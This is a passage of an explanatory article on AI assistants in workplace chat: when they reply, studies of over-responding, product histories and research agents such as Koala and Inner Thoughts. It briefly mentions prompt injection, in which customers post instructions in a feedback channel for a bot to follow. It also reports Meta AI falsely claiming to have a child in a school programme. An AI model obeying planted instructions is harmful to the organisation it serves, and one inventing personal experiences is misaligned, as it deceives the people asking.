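# AI assistants in team chat: when they speak, what they know about the organisation, and how they sound

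## Why team chat is hard for an assistant built for one-to-one conversation

An AI assistant in team chat is a program built on a large language model that has its own account in a workplace messaging application such as Slack, Microsoft Teams or Discord. It can read some or all of what employees write there, answer questions, look things up in company documents and, in newer versions, carry out work such as writing code. Companies ran simpler bots in these applications for years, but unlike those bots, a language model can produce a plausible reply to any message, including the great majority that are not addressed to it.

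In a one-to-one chat, every message is for the assistant and gets an answer, so models trained on these exchanges tend to answer. In a team channel, most messages are for somebody else, and many need no answer from anyone.

### How a channel works

A channel is a shared chat room, usually for one team or subject, where everyone who has joined can read everything. A thread is a side conversation attached to one message, which keeps a long exchange out of the main flow. A mention is an account's name typed after an @ sign, which notifies that person and shows everyone else who is supposed to reply. A reaction is an emoji attached to a message, which people use to acknowledge something without adding another message for others to read.

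Slack's software treats private chats and channels differently. In its guide for programmers, *Developing an agent*, an assistant receives an event for every message a user sends it privately, but the full code example for a channel runs only when somebody mentions the assistant. The guide describes an agent's work as a loop: receive input, reason, call tools, render output. The loop has no option to stay silent. It hardly needs one when a mention triggers the assistant, because a person has already decided that it should reply. The missing option becomes a problem when a developer sends the assistant every message in the channel without changing the loop.

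### Whose turn it is

Sociologists described how group talk differs from two-person talk long before chat assistants existed. Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974), in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, used recordings of everyday conversation to reduce the choice of next speaker to a few ordered rules. If the current speaker picks someone, for instance by asking them a question, that person alone has the right and the obligation to speak next. If the speaker picks nobody, anyone may start but nobody has to, and the first to start gets the turn. If nobody starts, the current speaker may carry on.

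When two people talk, the rules for taking turns are hardly noticeable, because whoever is silent now can count on speaking soon. With three people that is no longer guaranteed, and with four the conversation can split in two. Sacks and colleagues also noticed that the next turn tends to go to whoever spoke just before the current speaker, so in a larger group two people can keep talking for some time while the rest listen.

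Not all of this carries over to typed chat. In *Beyond What to Say*, a paper on agents that play the party game Werewolf, Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (2026) point out that speakers have to coordinate their pauses and overlaps, but a typed message is complete when it appears. The agent therefore has no end of a turn to detect and must decide at every moment whether to contribute. The rules for choosing the next speaker carry over better. A mention picks someone, and a question to the whole channel leaves the turn open. When a conversation splits, threads keep the parts separate. But the rule that the first to start gets the turn becomes awkward when one participant is a program, because an assistant that answers in three seconds will beat a colleague who knows the answer and is still typing it.

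In a conversation between two people, the listener is always the person addressed, but Goffman observed in *Forms of Talk* (1981) that a speaker in a larger group mostly addresses one person while the others take part without being addressed. An ordinary work channel also resembles what Goffman called an "open state of talk", in which people busy with a task have the right but not the obligation to start a short exchange and then fall silent again.

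*Using language* (Clark, 1996) gives useful names to the roles in a conversation. When Alan asks Barbara whether she has seen his dog, Barbara is the addressee. Connie, who is part of the conversation, is a side participant. Damon, who can hear it from nearby, is a bystander, or an eavesdropper if Alan does not know he is there. Alan must make it clear that Barbara should answer, and word the question so that Connie can follow, but he has no duty to help Damon understand. An assistant that reads a whole channel is at best a side participant, and often a bystander.

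In the channel of a small sales team, Marta mentions Owen and asks whether the slides for a customer called Harlow still show the old prices. Owen replies that they do, and that Jin will redo them after Thursday's meeting. Jin promises them for Friday, and Marta says there is no rush. An assistant with access to the company's files could reply to all four messages. It could quote the prices from the slides, offer to update them, propose a reminder for Friday and wish the team luck with Harlow. These replies would be relevant and polite, but the team wouldn't want any of them. Marta asked Owen, and he answered. He and Jin then settled who would do the work and when, and Marta ended the discussion by saying there was no rush.

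Whether the assistant should reply depends on facts outside the message, so small changes in the circumstances would reverse the verdict even if the question were worded almost the same. If Marta had asked the whole channel and nobody had answered for an hour, a one-line reply would save somebody trouble. It would also help if Jin had already replaced the slides that morning and Owen had not noticed.

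### Two errors and a threshold

An assistant can post a reply that nobody wanted, or stay silent when a reply would have helped. *When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026) defines a rate for each error. The False Interruption Rate is the share of moments calling for silence in which the agent speaks. The Missed Intervention Rate is the share of moments calling for a reply in which it stays silent. An agent can always lower one rate by letting the other rise, so how to balance them depends on how harmful each error is.

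A single unwanted reply does only modest harm in text chat. *Jarvis* (2026), a paper on a voice agent for group conversations, contrasts text with speech and points out that people can skim a chat message, put it off or ignore it while they carry on talking. But everyone in the channel sees the unwanted reply, and it may set off notifications on a dozen phones. People usually don't notice a missed reply, because nobody knows what the assistant would have written. Teams will therefore tend to complain about unwanted replies and overlook missed ones.

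The method for weighing the two goes back to Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a program that analysed each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the program may take the next step. The program either acts or does not, and the user either wants the help or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. Horvitz assigned a value to each and compared the expected value of acting with that of doing nothing.

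For a chat assistant the comparison comes down to three quantities. Let b be the benefit of a wanted reply over silence, c the cost of an unwanted reply compared with silence, and p the probability that the reply is wanted. Speaking then beats silence by pb − (1 − p)c on average. That is positive only if

p > c / (b + c).

If the two errors are equally harmful, the assistant should speak whenever a reply is more likely wanted than not. If an unwanted reply does four times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the assistant should speak only when p, the probability that a reply is wanted, exceeds 0.8. The formula already includes the harm of a missed reply, since b measures how much better off people are with the reply than without it.

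The threshold for speaking depends on the situation. Horvitz noted that unwanted help does more harm when the user is deep in other work, which raises the threshold, and that failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. Some research systems that score whether to speak make a similar adjustment. Tanaka and colleagues' Werewolf agent must rate a thought at least 4.0 out of 5 to voice it when anyone may speak next, and at least 4.3 when the group expects somebody else to answer.

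LookOut had one user, but a channel may have forty. Suppose a wanted reply does ten units of good in total, and an unwanted one does one unit of harm to each reader. In a channel of ten people, the assistant should post only if the probability that its reply is wanted is above 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5. In a channel of forty, that threshold rises to 40/(10 + 40), or 0.8. The same reply can therefore be worth posting in a project channel but not in a company-wide one.

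At middling probabilities, LookOut asked whether the user wanted help instead of acting or keeping quiet. A question is less of a nuisance than a wrong action, but asking works less well in a group, where everyone has to read the question. A private note to one person, or perhaps a reaction, comes closer to the unobtrusive question that Horvitz described.

### Why a small error rate still produces many unwanted replies

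The threshold is demanding in practice because few messages call for a reply. Suppose a channel gets 200 messages a day, and 10 of them deserve a reply from the assistant. An agent that answers 90% of those 10, and wrongly answers 10% of the other 190, posts 9 wanted replies and 19 unwanted ones. Handling 90% of each group correctly is respectable by the usual standards for a classifier (a model that sorts messages into categories such as "reply" and "ignore"), yet about two thirds of this agent's replies are unwanted. If it wrongly answered only 1% of the 190, it would post about 2 unwanted replies a day.

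If an unwanted reply does four times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the first agent does far more harm than good. The second does slightly more good than harm, with 9 units gained and 7.6 lost. It would break even at an error rate of about 1.2%. An assistant that spoke only when mentioned would do better than either if it replied on just 2 of the 10 occasions when a reply was wanted and never replied when one wasn't.

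The same calculation works with measured rates. Nama and colleagues had a language model write 16,000 artificial group conversations, with a decision to speak or stay silent at each turn, and used them to test and train other models. One was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that is old by late-2026 standards. They tested it before training it themselves, then after training it on examples, and again after adding reinforcement learning, which rewards good decisions and penalises bad ones.

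| Agent | Deserving messages answered | Other messages answered | Wanted replies per day | Unwanted replies per day | Net value in units of b, if c = 4b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented agent, 10% error | 90% | 10% | 9 | 19 | −67 |
| Invented agent, 1% error | 90% | 1% | 9 | 2 | +1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained for the task | 87% | 73% | 9 | 139 | −547 |
| The same, trained on examples | 48% | 4% | 5 | 8 | −29 |
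| The same, with reinforcement learning | 81% | 23% | 8 | 43 | −164 |

The last three rows apply rates from artificial conversations to an imaginary channel, so the pattern matters more than the daily counts, which are only a rough guide. About one turn in seven called for a reply in the artificial conversations, compared with one in twenty in the imaginary channel. Training on examples cut the interruptions by a factor of about sixteen, but the assistant then missed half the occasions for a reply. Reinforcement learning recovered most of those occasions but brought back many of the interruptions. Whether that last step was an improvement depends on c, and at four to one it was not.

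Newer models still mistime their messages, mostly by posting too early. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, had 89 people hold 35 typed group chats about research questions or plans for trips and events. Afterwards the participants wrote 384 factual messages that an assistant could usefully have contributed, and marked where in the chat each would have been welcome. The researchers then replayed the chats to 15 current models, one turn at a time, and let each model choose when to post a given message. The models posted before any participant would have accepted the message in 46.4% of cases, and too late in only 1.0%. When the same models could look back over the whole chat, they chose some participant's ideal spot 57.8% of the time, compared with 19.0% when they saw the chat turn by turn.

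The models' written reasoning suggests why. In 92.8% of their justifications for posting, they argued that the message fitted the current point in the conversation. They considered waiting in only 0.14%. An assistant would make the same mistake with Marta's question about the slides, where it could easily establish that a reply was relevant, but relevance is little evidence that anyone wants to hear from it.

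Outsiders given the same live task were also early, in 39.7% of cases, so part of the difficulty is guessing where a conversation is heading. The participants agreed on a single best spot for only 30% of the messages, though for 77% there was a stretch they all found acceptable. Real channels are likely to be harder, because Wang and colleagues gave the models messages that people mostly wanted. Only 44 of 1,091 judgments were that the message should not appear at all. The study therefore tests when to speak far more than whether to speak, which is the larger question in a busy work channel.

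### Too many replies, too little knowledge, the wrong tone

People who share a channel with an assistant run into three problems. The assistant replies too much (over-responding), and the worst cases are unprompted replies, which it posts when nobody has mentioned it or asked it anything. It also knows too little about the organisation, such as who is responsible for what, which document is current, what the team decided last week and what should not be shared outside the group. Finally, its messages can sound wrong because they are too long, too formal, too cheerful, or too quick to offer praise and emoji.

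Tone affects the threshold for speaking because it changes how much a reply helps and how much it burdens readers. Six paragraphs in answer to a yes-or-no question take everyone longer to read than one line would, and they help the person who asked less. An assistant also cannot estimate p, the probability that a reply is wanted, without knowing what the people in the channel already know.

"Situational awareness" here means knowing who is present, what they are working on, what is current and what may be shared. AI safety researchers use the phrase differently, for a model's knowledge that it is a model and may be undergoing a test. Chat platforms supply a little of the workplace kind. Slack, for instance, can show an assistant which channel, thread or document a user has open, but not whether the team has abandoned that document.

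Team chat is hard for an assistant to follow because people leave out what their colleagues already know. Clark calls this shared knowledge common ground, and it grows with time spent together. *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) showed that how speakers refer to things depends on whether the listener has been part of the conversation. In the study, people described odd-looking figures to one partner and then to a second. With the first partner, long descriptions shrank to short names. Speakers kept using those names if the second partner had been a silent participant in the first conversation. If the second partner had not been a participant, the references became less efficient, even when that person had heard the whole conversation and seen the figures. Colleagues in a channel also use short names with each other, so an assistant that joins later and reads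 the full history is reading messages written for people who needed less explanation.

An assistant in that position responds too often because it treats settled matters as open. In the Harlow example, a program that did not know Jin owned the slides would treat the problem as one nobody had picked up. Missing knowledge can also make an assistant too quiet. *Speak for Me* (2026) describes an agent that stands in for an absent colleague at a meeting. Its most common failure was staying silent when the colleague would have spoken. Giving the model more of the raw transcript did not fix this, but keeping an explicit, structured record of the state of the meeting helped.

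Replying too often makes the assistant's ignorance worse. People who tire of it mute it, remove it from the channel or move the real discussion to private messages it cannot see. They also stop correcting its mistakes, because a correction may prompt another reply. The assistant then sees less of the work and gets less feedback on what it does see, so it becomes worse at guessing who wants to hear from it.

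## Early chat bots and assistants that answered everything or only when called

Companies had bots in team chat long before they had language models, and those bots followed fixed rules. Slackbot, which comes with Slack, delivered reminders and notices and posted "custom responses" that employees wrote. Somebody could store the office Wi-Fi password as the response to "wifi password", for example, and Slackbot would post it in any channel where a member typed those words. If a message contained several trigger phrases, Slackbot responded only to the longest, according to Slack's help pages.

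A rule like this matches characters regardless of meaning, so Slackbot responded the same way to a colleague asking for the password and to one complaining that it had changed. In January 2024 a change to Slack's software set off stored responses in channels where nobody expected them, and Slack rolled the change back. Nobody could turn off all of Slackbot's notifications, and Slack advised people who got too many messages to ask an owner or administrator for help.

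Bots that kept to a schedule annoyed some people too. *Understanding Chatbot-mediated Task Management* (2018) tested TaskBot, which let people in Microsoft Teams create a task during a conversation and reminded them of it later. Users liked not having to open a separate tool, but five of them found the reminders invasive or annoying. Some said there were too many, and others said they came at random times and interrupted them while they were concentrating. Horvitz had argued that unwanted help does the most harm at such moments.

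*Diplomat* (2021) put an agent into group discussions of about five people, where it supplied links and nudged members who were saying too little or too much. About half the participants said they would include it in another conversation, and about a quarter disliked it, calling it "annoying" and "not super useful". The people nudged about how much they spoke reacted best, but there were only four, of whom two were positive and two neutral.

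### Two ways to receive messages

The first language-model apps for Slack mostly did not have to decide when to speak. In 2023 Salesforce, which owns Slack, announced a ChatGPT app that could summarise conversations, research topics and draft replies. These jobs serve one person who has asked for them, and a draft reaches the channel only if that person posts it, though Futurism mocked the app as one more annoyance in Slack.

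An assistant that has its own account in a channel needs a rule for when to speak, and its developer largely sets that rule by choosing which messages Slack sends it. With the `app_mention` option, the app receives only messages that mention it. If someone mentions it in a conversation it has not joined, Slack offers to invite it. With the other option, the app receives every message in the public channels it belongs to, and the developer has to write the rule for what to do with them. Slack directs developers who want only the messages meant for their app to `app_mention`.

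Anthropic's early Claude app for Slack answered in channels only when mentioned. Slack told users of the beta version to tag @Claude, which would reply in a thread that everyone could see, and to tag it again for each follow-up. They could leave out the mention only in a private chat. The sample Slack bot in a guide from AI SDK, a toolkit for programmers, also responds to mentions and private messages. It ignores private messages from bots so that it doesn't answer itself.

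Waiting for a mention keeps unwanted replies rare, and it spares the developer from having to estimate whether a reply is wanted.

### What an assistant misses when it waits for a mention

Some of these apps could not see what people had written before the mention. When somebody tags one of Flowgent's agents in a channel, the agent receives only that message, according to Flowgent's *Message behaviour of the Slack integration*. If Jin promised the Harlow slides for Friday and Marta then tagged such an agent with "can you put that in the calendar?", the agent would not receive Jin's message and so could not identify what "that" referred to.

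Inside a thread, the same agent gets the thread's full history. But it sees each person as an ID code, so it could not match a code to Jin unless its instructions listed the names. It also sees its own code, and Flowgent warns that this can lead it to mistake who is being addressed.

A developer can avoid much of this, since what triggers an assistant and what it can read once triggered are separate choices. Slack explained to users that the Claude app also waited for a mention, but then used the earlier messages in the thread as context. Threads are easier to handle than channels because they have a clear beginning. A channel may hold years of messages, so the developer has to decide how far back the assistant should look.

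More context doesn't help if nobody thinks to call the assistant. In the version of the Harlow story where Jin had already replaced the slides that morning, Marta and Owen would have believed that the old prices were still there. Neither would have had a reason to ask, so an assistant that waited for a mention would not have corrected the mistake.

Yentabot, a Slack bot that answered questions by searching a workspace's old messages, was a little easier to call. Members of a Slack community for the programming language Kotlin learned from the message *Folks, we're going to try out Yentabot* that they could either mention the bot or put a certain emoji on someone else's question, which let anyone reading the channel call it without writing a message. One member asked whether it would otherwise reply to every message to say that it didn't know the answer. Jonah Stiennon, one of its makers,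 said that it answered only when called. When another member asked for replies to go into threads, Stiennon promised the change within a couple of hours.

Yentabot also used what it had read in one channel to answer questions in others. That made it more useful, but would be risky in a company with confidential channels.

### What happens when an assistant answers everything

The Kotlin member's worry came true for users of Guru, which sells software for company wikis. *Problems with Suggested Answers in Slack* (Maher, 2024) describes turning on a Guru feature that replied to questions in Slack. Maher, who worked at a software company, started with the general engineering channel because people there often asked about practices and policies that the company had already documented. But the bot also tried to answer when people asked what colleagues thought of an idea, whether a meeting was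 still on or what the team should do next.

Maher then tried to get rid of the bot. Removing the channel in Guru's settings had no effect, and neither did expelling the bot from the channel and adding it again. Maher then removed the whole app from Slack, but Guru still listed it as installed and Maher could not add it back. Guru's community manager, Noah Carpenter, called the trouble with removal a bug, and a week later Maher reported that it was fixed. Carpenter also agreed that the bot could be more selective about what it answered.

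Ten months later another customer, Kelly Lillis, wrote in the same discussion that the answers were pretty good when the bot found something. When it found nothing, it posted an apology and suggested rephrasing the question. Colleagues were already getting annoyed, and Lillis feared that they would start ignoring the bot. Carpenter replied that customers could not turn the apologies off. Yet it was easy to identify when the bot should stay silent here, since the software had already registered that the search returned nothing. It is much harder to tell whether a question about next week's plans is meant for colleagues, because the wiki may well contain a page on the subject.

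A user of Discourse, a forum program with built-in chat, had a similar experience after adding an AI account to a private group conversation. The AI answered every message, whether or not anyone had mentioned it, and the user could not remove it because Discourse had no way to expel a member from a chat. Another user suggested that an administrator take over the AI's account, leave the conversation from there and log out. Someone who had made the same mistake said that the AI was usable in ordinary channels, where people mentioned it, and in one-to-one chats, but not in private groups. The software probably treated the group as a one-to-one chat with extra people in it.

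A bot that answers everything can also work in a channel set up for it. Mintlify, which makes software for publishing technical documentation, let customers choose between a bot that answered mentions and one that answered every message in a single channel, and suggested creating a channel called #ask-ai for the second. People who post there want an answer from the bot, whereas few messages in ordinary channels need one, but they have to leave the conversation where their question came up. Mintlify no longer offers the bot to new customers.

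An assistant that reads every message is also exposed to anything outsiders post in the channel. In Willison's (2026) interview *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Anthropic employee Thariq Shihipar advised companies against building their own AI bots for Slack. He gave the example of a channel that collects customer feedback, where a customer can post instructions for a bot that reads it, an attack known as prompt injection. Shihipar had a competing product to promote, but the risk does not depend on who built the bot.

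### Deciding message by message

*My coworkers are GPT-4 bots, and we all hang out on Slack* describes something between the two designs. Soon after GPT-4 was released in 2023, a programmer and a friend filled a Slack workspace with invented colleagues. The first, a developer called Diana, replied whenever a message contained "Diana", "she" or "her". Because "there" contains "her", Diana interrupted at random, and the friends could not discuss the bot without getting a reply. It also saw none of the earlier messages.

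The programmer then wrote a program that received every message but answered only some. It used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper and faster model than GPT-4, to determine whether each message needed a reply, who should give it, and which emoji would suit it. The possible repliers included the humans, so the program could leave a question for one of them to answer. If one of the bots was to reply, GPT-4 was given the saved conversation and wrote the message. If no reply was needed, the program just added the emoji.

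The cheap model sometimes chose the wrong colleague, so GPT-4 was instructed to pass on any message that was not meant for the character it was playing. Bots could also trigger each other with mentions, so the programmer limited the number of consecutive bot messages. When the limit was reached, a bot that had not taken part in the exchange stepped in to end it.

The two friends were pleased with the result, but this is weak evidence that the method would suit an ordinary team, because they used the bots mostly for entertainment and enjoyed having them interject. The programmer did not count how often the cheap model was wrong. In a channel of forty people, an emoji on every message that needed no reply might also become annoying.

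Meta tried a simpler test on Facebook, where its AI answered a question in a group if nobody had responded within an hour. A short answer to Marta's question would also have been welcome after an hour's silence. But the results on Facebook could still be terrible. In an education forum, Meta AI claimed to have a child in a New York programme for gifted pupils. Willison (2024) called that reply "inexcusable" and the experiment "unwanted, unreviewed AI generated text". Waiting an hour keeps a program from answering before people who were about to reply. But while Marta wanted a fact that was in a file, a parent who asks other parents about a school wants to hear from someone with a child there.

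### How often teams remove these bots

Teams have removed bots for reasons other than too many replies. In March 2023 a member of the Kotlin community accidentally added Yentabot to a channel and asked for help undoing it. Alina Dolgikh of JetBrains, which develops Kotlin, removed it about six minutes later (*Hello! I'm a bot which answers questions based on historical messages*, 2023). One member wanted to keep it because it looked useful. Another, Kirill Grouchnikov, preferred answers from people, found the bot's wording far too confident and proposed the word "botsplaining". He also pointed out that Kotlin changes with every release, so last year's right answer may be wrong today. A bot that learns from old messages is especially prone to giving outdated answers.

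The evidence that teams repeatedly add and then remove such bots consists of posts by individuals such as Maher, and people with a complaint are more likely to post than people who are content. These posts explain why someone wanted a bot gone and how hard it was to remove, but they don't show how many teams have added and then removed one.

AI companies have better information about their own failures. Wu told Willison that Anthropic gives new features to its employees first and releases only the ones that enough employees keep using. Such a rule would stop an irritating chat agent before customers saw it. But Wu did not name any Slack agent that had failed this test or say how many features fail it.

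### ChatGPT's group chats

OpenAI's group chats in ChatGPT were the first mass product whose maker said it had taught the model when to stay quiet. The company piloted them in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan from 13 November 2025 and began extending them to all logged-in users worldwide a week later. One person could invite up to twenty others, such as friends planning a trip or colleagues drafting an outline. According to OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), the model responded or stayed quiet depending on the context of the conversation, but always answered when a message included "ChatGPT". It could also react with an emoji, and each group could give it instructions about context and tone.

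ChatGPT did not use its memories of individual members in a group chat, and it formed no new memories there. This protected members' privacy, but the model had no information about a team beyond what members wrote in the chat or put in the instructions. Its replies counted towards the usage limit of the person it was answering, while messages between people did not count. An unwanted reply could therefore use up some of that person's allowance as well as distract them.

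OpenAI published no figures with the announcement on how often the model made the right choice. TechRadar's *ChatGPT enters the group chat globally* describes a test in which the model helped a group choose a film and returned to the subject after a digression about snacks. The reviewer also found that it would not join an argument about where to have dinner unless somebody brought it in, and that the chats depended heavily on people knowing when to tag it, much as they would with a bot that waits for a mention. The training may have prevented interruptions mainly by making the model reluctant to speak at all, though one reviewer's experience is not enough evidence to be sure.

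The product lasted less than eight months in its full form. Since 9 July 2026 nobody has been able to start or join a group chat. Existing chats are read-only in the UK, and members elsewhere can keep writing for as long as OpenAI leaves messaging on. OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* said that the company wanted to simplify ChatGPT and would apply what it had learned to other collaborative features. It did not mention complaints about the model speaking too much or too little. Lack of demand may explain the closure, since Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) noted at the launch that most users had so far preferred to talk to AI alone.

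### The rebuilt Slackbot

In January 2026 Salesforce replaced the old rule-based Slackbot with an AI agent of the same name. It can search an employee's messages and files, draft emails and look up calendar events. It works as a personal assistant that an employee opens to ask for something, and it draws only on what that employee is allowed to see. This design largely avoids interrupting channels and lets the assistant use much more context than a bot that sees a single message.

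People still objected to the new Slackbot because it arrived whether they wanted it or not. Gizmodo's *Your Slack Is Infected With an AI Agent Now* described it as a coworker "you just can't avoid", and its subheading was "@Slackbot disable yourself." On the Business+ plan, Slack made it available to all members by default unless all AI features were off. Administrators could disable it or opt the whole organisation out, but Gizmodo mentioned no such option for individual employees. Employees could leave it unopened, but removing it was up to the organisation, much as it had been with the old Slackbot's notifications.

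The new features spread in the same way over the following months. Stanford University IT's *Reclaim Your Time* told staff that Slack's AI tools would turn on automatically on 25 March. One tool sends a short summary of chosen channels each morning, and Stanford suggested that people could then mute those channels and rely on mentions for alerts. TweakTown's *Slackbot gets 30 new AI upgrades* reported that a more limited Slackbot was also due to reach the free and Pro plans from April.

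Salesforce's own account of the reception is much warmer. In *5 Strategies Slack Used to Design an AI Agent People Love*, the company recalled that employees who tested the agent used it to prepare for meetings and find old conversations, and even started a channel for fan art. The account is marketing and contains no usage figures, but it does report one complaint about early versions. Slackbot showed a running description of what it was doing while it worked. People found this helpful when something went wrong, but said it also took up too much space and distracted them from the answer.

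According to Slack, Claude Tag, an agent built for whole teams, replaced the Claude app from 3 August.

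## Two research systems that decide whether to speak: Koala and Inner Thoughts

Most of the products described so far either waited for a mention or answered everything. Koala, built at IBM, and Inner Thoughts, built by a group led from the University of California, Los Angeles, are research systems from 2025 that instead drafted something to say after each message and posted it only if it scored highly enough. Their makers also published details that companies tend to keep private, such as prompts, scoring rules and complaints from users.

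### How Koala chose when to contribute

Houde, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling AI Agent Participation in Group Conversations*, added Koala to Slack channels as an extra member of brainstorming groups. The first version ran on Llama 2, a 2023 model. After each message, the model filled in a short form. It named the sender and the addressee, wrote Koala's possible reply, listed the reply's strengths and weaknesses, rated its value from 0 to 100, and decided whether to submit it or pass. The group saw only the submitted replies.

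A sample conversation in the prompt showed the model what the values meant. When someone wishes the group good morning, the reply "Good morning!" gets 10 and Koala passes. A reply praising a colleague's suggestion gets 30, and Koala passes again. When someone asks how the group should choose between its options, a proposal to vote gets 80 and Koala submits it.

The model could not reliably tell who a message was for, so the researchers added code that could overrule it. The code forced a reply if the message contained Koala's name and blocked one if it contained another participant's name. Matching names is crude, as the programmer with the invented colleague Diana had found. Koala would have replied even to "I'd rather not use Koala's idea". In the Harlow example, Marta's question names Owen, so the code would have kept Koala out, which is the right result unless Jin has already replaced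 the slides.

Koala could speak only in response to a new message, so it could not break a silence, for instance to answer a question that had gone an hour without a reply. Its scoring was also weak because the model rated its own replies, and rated them on how much they would add rather than how likely anyone was to want them. Houde and colleagues judged its decisions about whether to speak to be poor.

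### What the brainstorming groups objected to

The first study had 18 participants, all IBM employees, in six groups of three who had worked together before. Each group brainstormed for three minutes in each of three rounds, on questions such as what to give away at a customer conference. The first round had no AI. In the second, a reactive Koala replied only to messages that used its name, and in the third, a proactive Koala also decided for itself whether to speak. After each round, the group picked its three best ideas and filled in a survey.

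Thirteen of the 18 participants preferred the reactive version of Koala, and nobody preferred working without Koala. People in all six groups found the proactive version distracting. It wrote too much, too often and too soon, and one participant compared it to "a pedantic student" who left no room for others. Another said the group had lost a race against the machines because Koala's fluent answers always came first. Several people asked for a delay so that humans could answer first. Every group used the versions in the same order, so tiredness may explain some of the irritation, but probably not most of it, given how specific the complaints were.

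The transcripts show that Koala gave the groups a lot to read. *Group Brainstorming with an AI Agent* (Muller, Houde and colleagues, 2024) reports that Koala produced 124 of the 171 ideas in the two rounds with AI, but only a third of the ideas the groups chose. By one of the paper's counts, nobody took up 84 of Koala's ideas. Another count gives only 82 neglected ideas from people and Koala together, so the first figure must be somewhat too high, but the groups still ignored more than half of Koala's ideas.

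Groups were more likely to choose an idea if both Koala and a person had contributed to it. Both had contributed to 28 of the 36 ideas that the groups chose, compared with 39 of the 135 they did not choose. This doesn't prove that Koala improved the ideas, since a group may also spend more time on an idea it already likes.

Some participants thought that Koala narrowed their thinking. One group began by asking it for answers and then mostly chose among them. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) reports a way to avoid this, based on a study of pairs who held discussions with an agent called Lisa. When Lisa stayed in the background until someone invited it to join, people often came up with ideas on their own first, and Lisa then reworked them.

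### Koala II and the controls people asked for

For the second version, Houde and colleagues switched to Llama 3, which made fewer factual errors in their tests and could take in more of the conversation. They rewrote the prompt to ask for more targeted suggestions and constructive criticism. They also added a settings panel that anyone in the group could open at any time. It let people switch between the reactive and proactive versions, set the minimum value a reply needed to be posted (50, 75 or 90), move Koala's replies into threads, and shorten messages of more than 1,000 characters.

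Nine months after the first study, 14 of the 18 participants came back. They brainstormed once with Koala II, looked through the settings, and brainstormed again. They found it quieter, better timed and more likely to stay on the subject. Some still found it irritating, and one was put off by how often it wrote "that's a great idea!" No group switched Koala II to the reactive version, although most people had preferred that version in the first study. The participants didn't try a reactive Koala II for comparison. The model, the prompt and the settings had all changed, so the study cannot show which of them helped.

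Participants rated the settings 4.46 out of 5 for usefulness on average, but some did not work as they expected. Three groups moved Koala's replies into threads to reduce distraction, but found that checking everyone's threads distracted them more. The threshold also confused people, because a "high" setting made Koala speak less and one participant had assumed it would make Koala speak more.

From both studies the researchers drew up a list of what people might want to control.

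| What to control | What participants suggested |
|---|---|
| When the agent speaks | Let people start first; hold off while someone is typing; match the group's pace; ask permission |
| What it says | More conventional or wilder ideas; limits on length; one message instead of several |
| How it sounds | A scale from formal to friendly; a separate level of enthusiasm |
| Where it posts | In the channel or in a thread |
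| How people change its behaviour | A settings panel; a role; a persona; a request in the chat |
| Who may change it | Anyone in a small group; an administrator in a big channel; a majority vote |

These suggestions conflict. A request in the chat feels natural, but one participant pointed out that it gives everyone else two more irrelevant messages to read. Changing a setting on the panel avoids the extra messages, but it alters the agent for people who may not know about the change. One participant who changed a setting felt intrusive afterwards, though the colleague concerned did not mind. Another compared the settings to an office thermostat that only a few people may touch.

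People will try to control an agent by talking to it even if it has no settings. In the first study, a participant asked Koala to "leave the rest to us, ok?" In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, when the agent, Lisa, was a full member of the discussion and had no other controls, people told it to "hold up" until they had finished. An agent for group chat therefore has to treat such a remark as a lasting instruction, not just as another message to answer.

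### Why predicting the next speaker did not work

Before Inner Thoughts, many researchers treated the decision to speak as a prediction problem. A model read the last few messages, predicted who would speak next, and wrote a message if that was the agent. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on group chat logs in which annotators had marked who each message was for. About 95% of the messages were open to everyone.

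GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, named the next speaker correctly 69.7% of the time when a message was meant for a particular person. When a message was open to anyone, it was right 12.1% of the time, no better than guessing. This fits the turn-taking rules of Sacks and colleagues, in which an open message does not select the next speaker. The researchers then allowed "anyone" as an answer and trained the older GPT-3.5 on examples, after which it got 81% right. A model can learn to recognise whether a message is open to anyone, but that does not settle whether the model should reply.

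Those scores are now out of date, but models from 2026 still have trouble with the open case, as Wang and colleagues showed when models posted early in their replayed chats. Tanaka and colleagues reviewed other recent work on when to speak or stay silent, and concluded that developers have to model silence or train for it, because it does not emerge from general language ability.

Liu and colleagues looked for the missing information by asking people what they had been thinking. Twenty-four people held short group chats in Slack, then went through each chat message by message and explained what they had wanted to say and why they had or hadn't said it. Relevance came up most often, in 77 remarks. People also mentioned filling a gap in what others knew (33), leaving room for others (33), originality (16) and urgency (14). Some held back because somebody else seemed about to speak. An agent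 that judges its replies mainly by relevance, as the models in Wang and colleagues' study did, leaves out most of these reasons.

### Inner Thoughts, stage by stage

A "thought" in this system is a note of fewer than 15 words that the model writes and the group does not see. The agent goes through five stages each time something happens in the chat.

The first stage is a trigger, which is either a new message or ten seconds without one. The pause lets the agent restart a conversation that has died down, which Koala could not do.

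Next, the program searches the agent's memory, which holds its background knowledge, its goals and its earlier thoughts. A model also writes a one-sentence interpretation of the latest message, because the words alone may not reveal what the person meant. Each memory then gets a score:

saliency = (the higher of its similarity to the message and to the interpretation) × weight × 0.95^t

The weight is the memory's importance, which a user can set, and t is the number of steps since the program last used that memory. The program retrieves memories that score above 0.3.

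In the third stage the model writes new thoughts. Some are quick reactions to the latest messages, and others draw on the retrieved memories and the longer conversation. Liu and colleagues call these System 1 and System 2 thoughts, after a psychological theory of fast and slow thinking. An unused thought stays in memory, and the agent can bring it up later if the conversation turns to that subject.

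The fourth stage scores each thought for what the researchers call intrinsic motivation. The model first gives reasons for expressing the thought at this moment and then reasons against. Asking for both made its ratings less inflated. It then rates the thought from 1 to 5. The program doesn't simply take the most likely rating, but uses the probability that the model assigns to each one:

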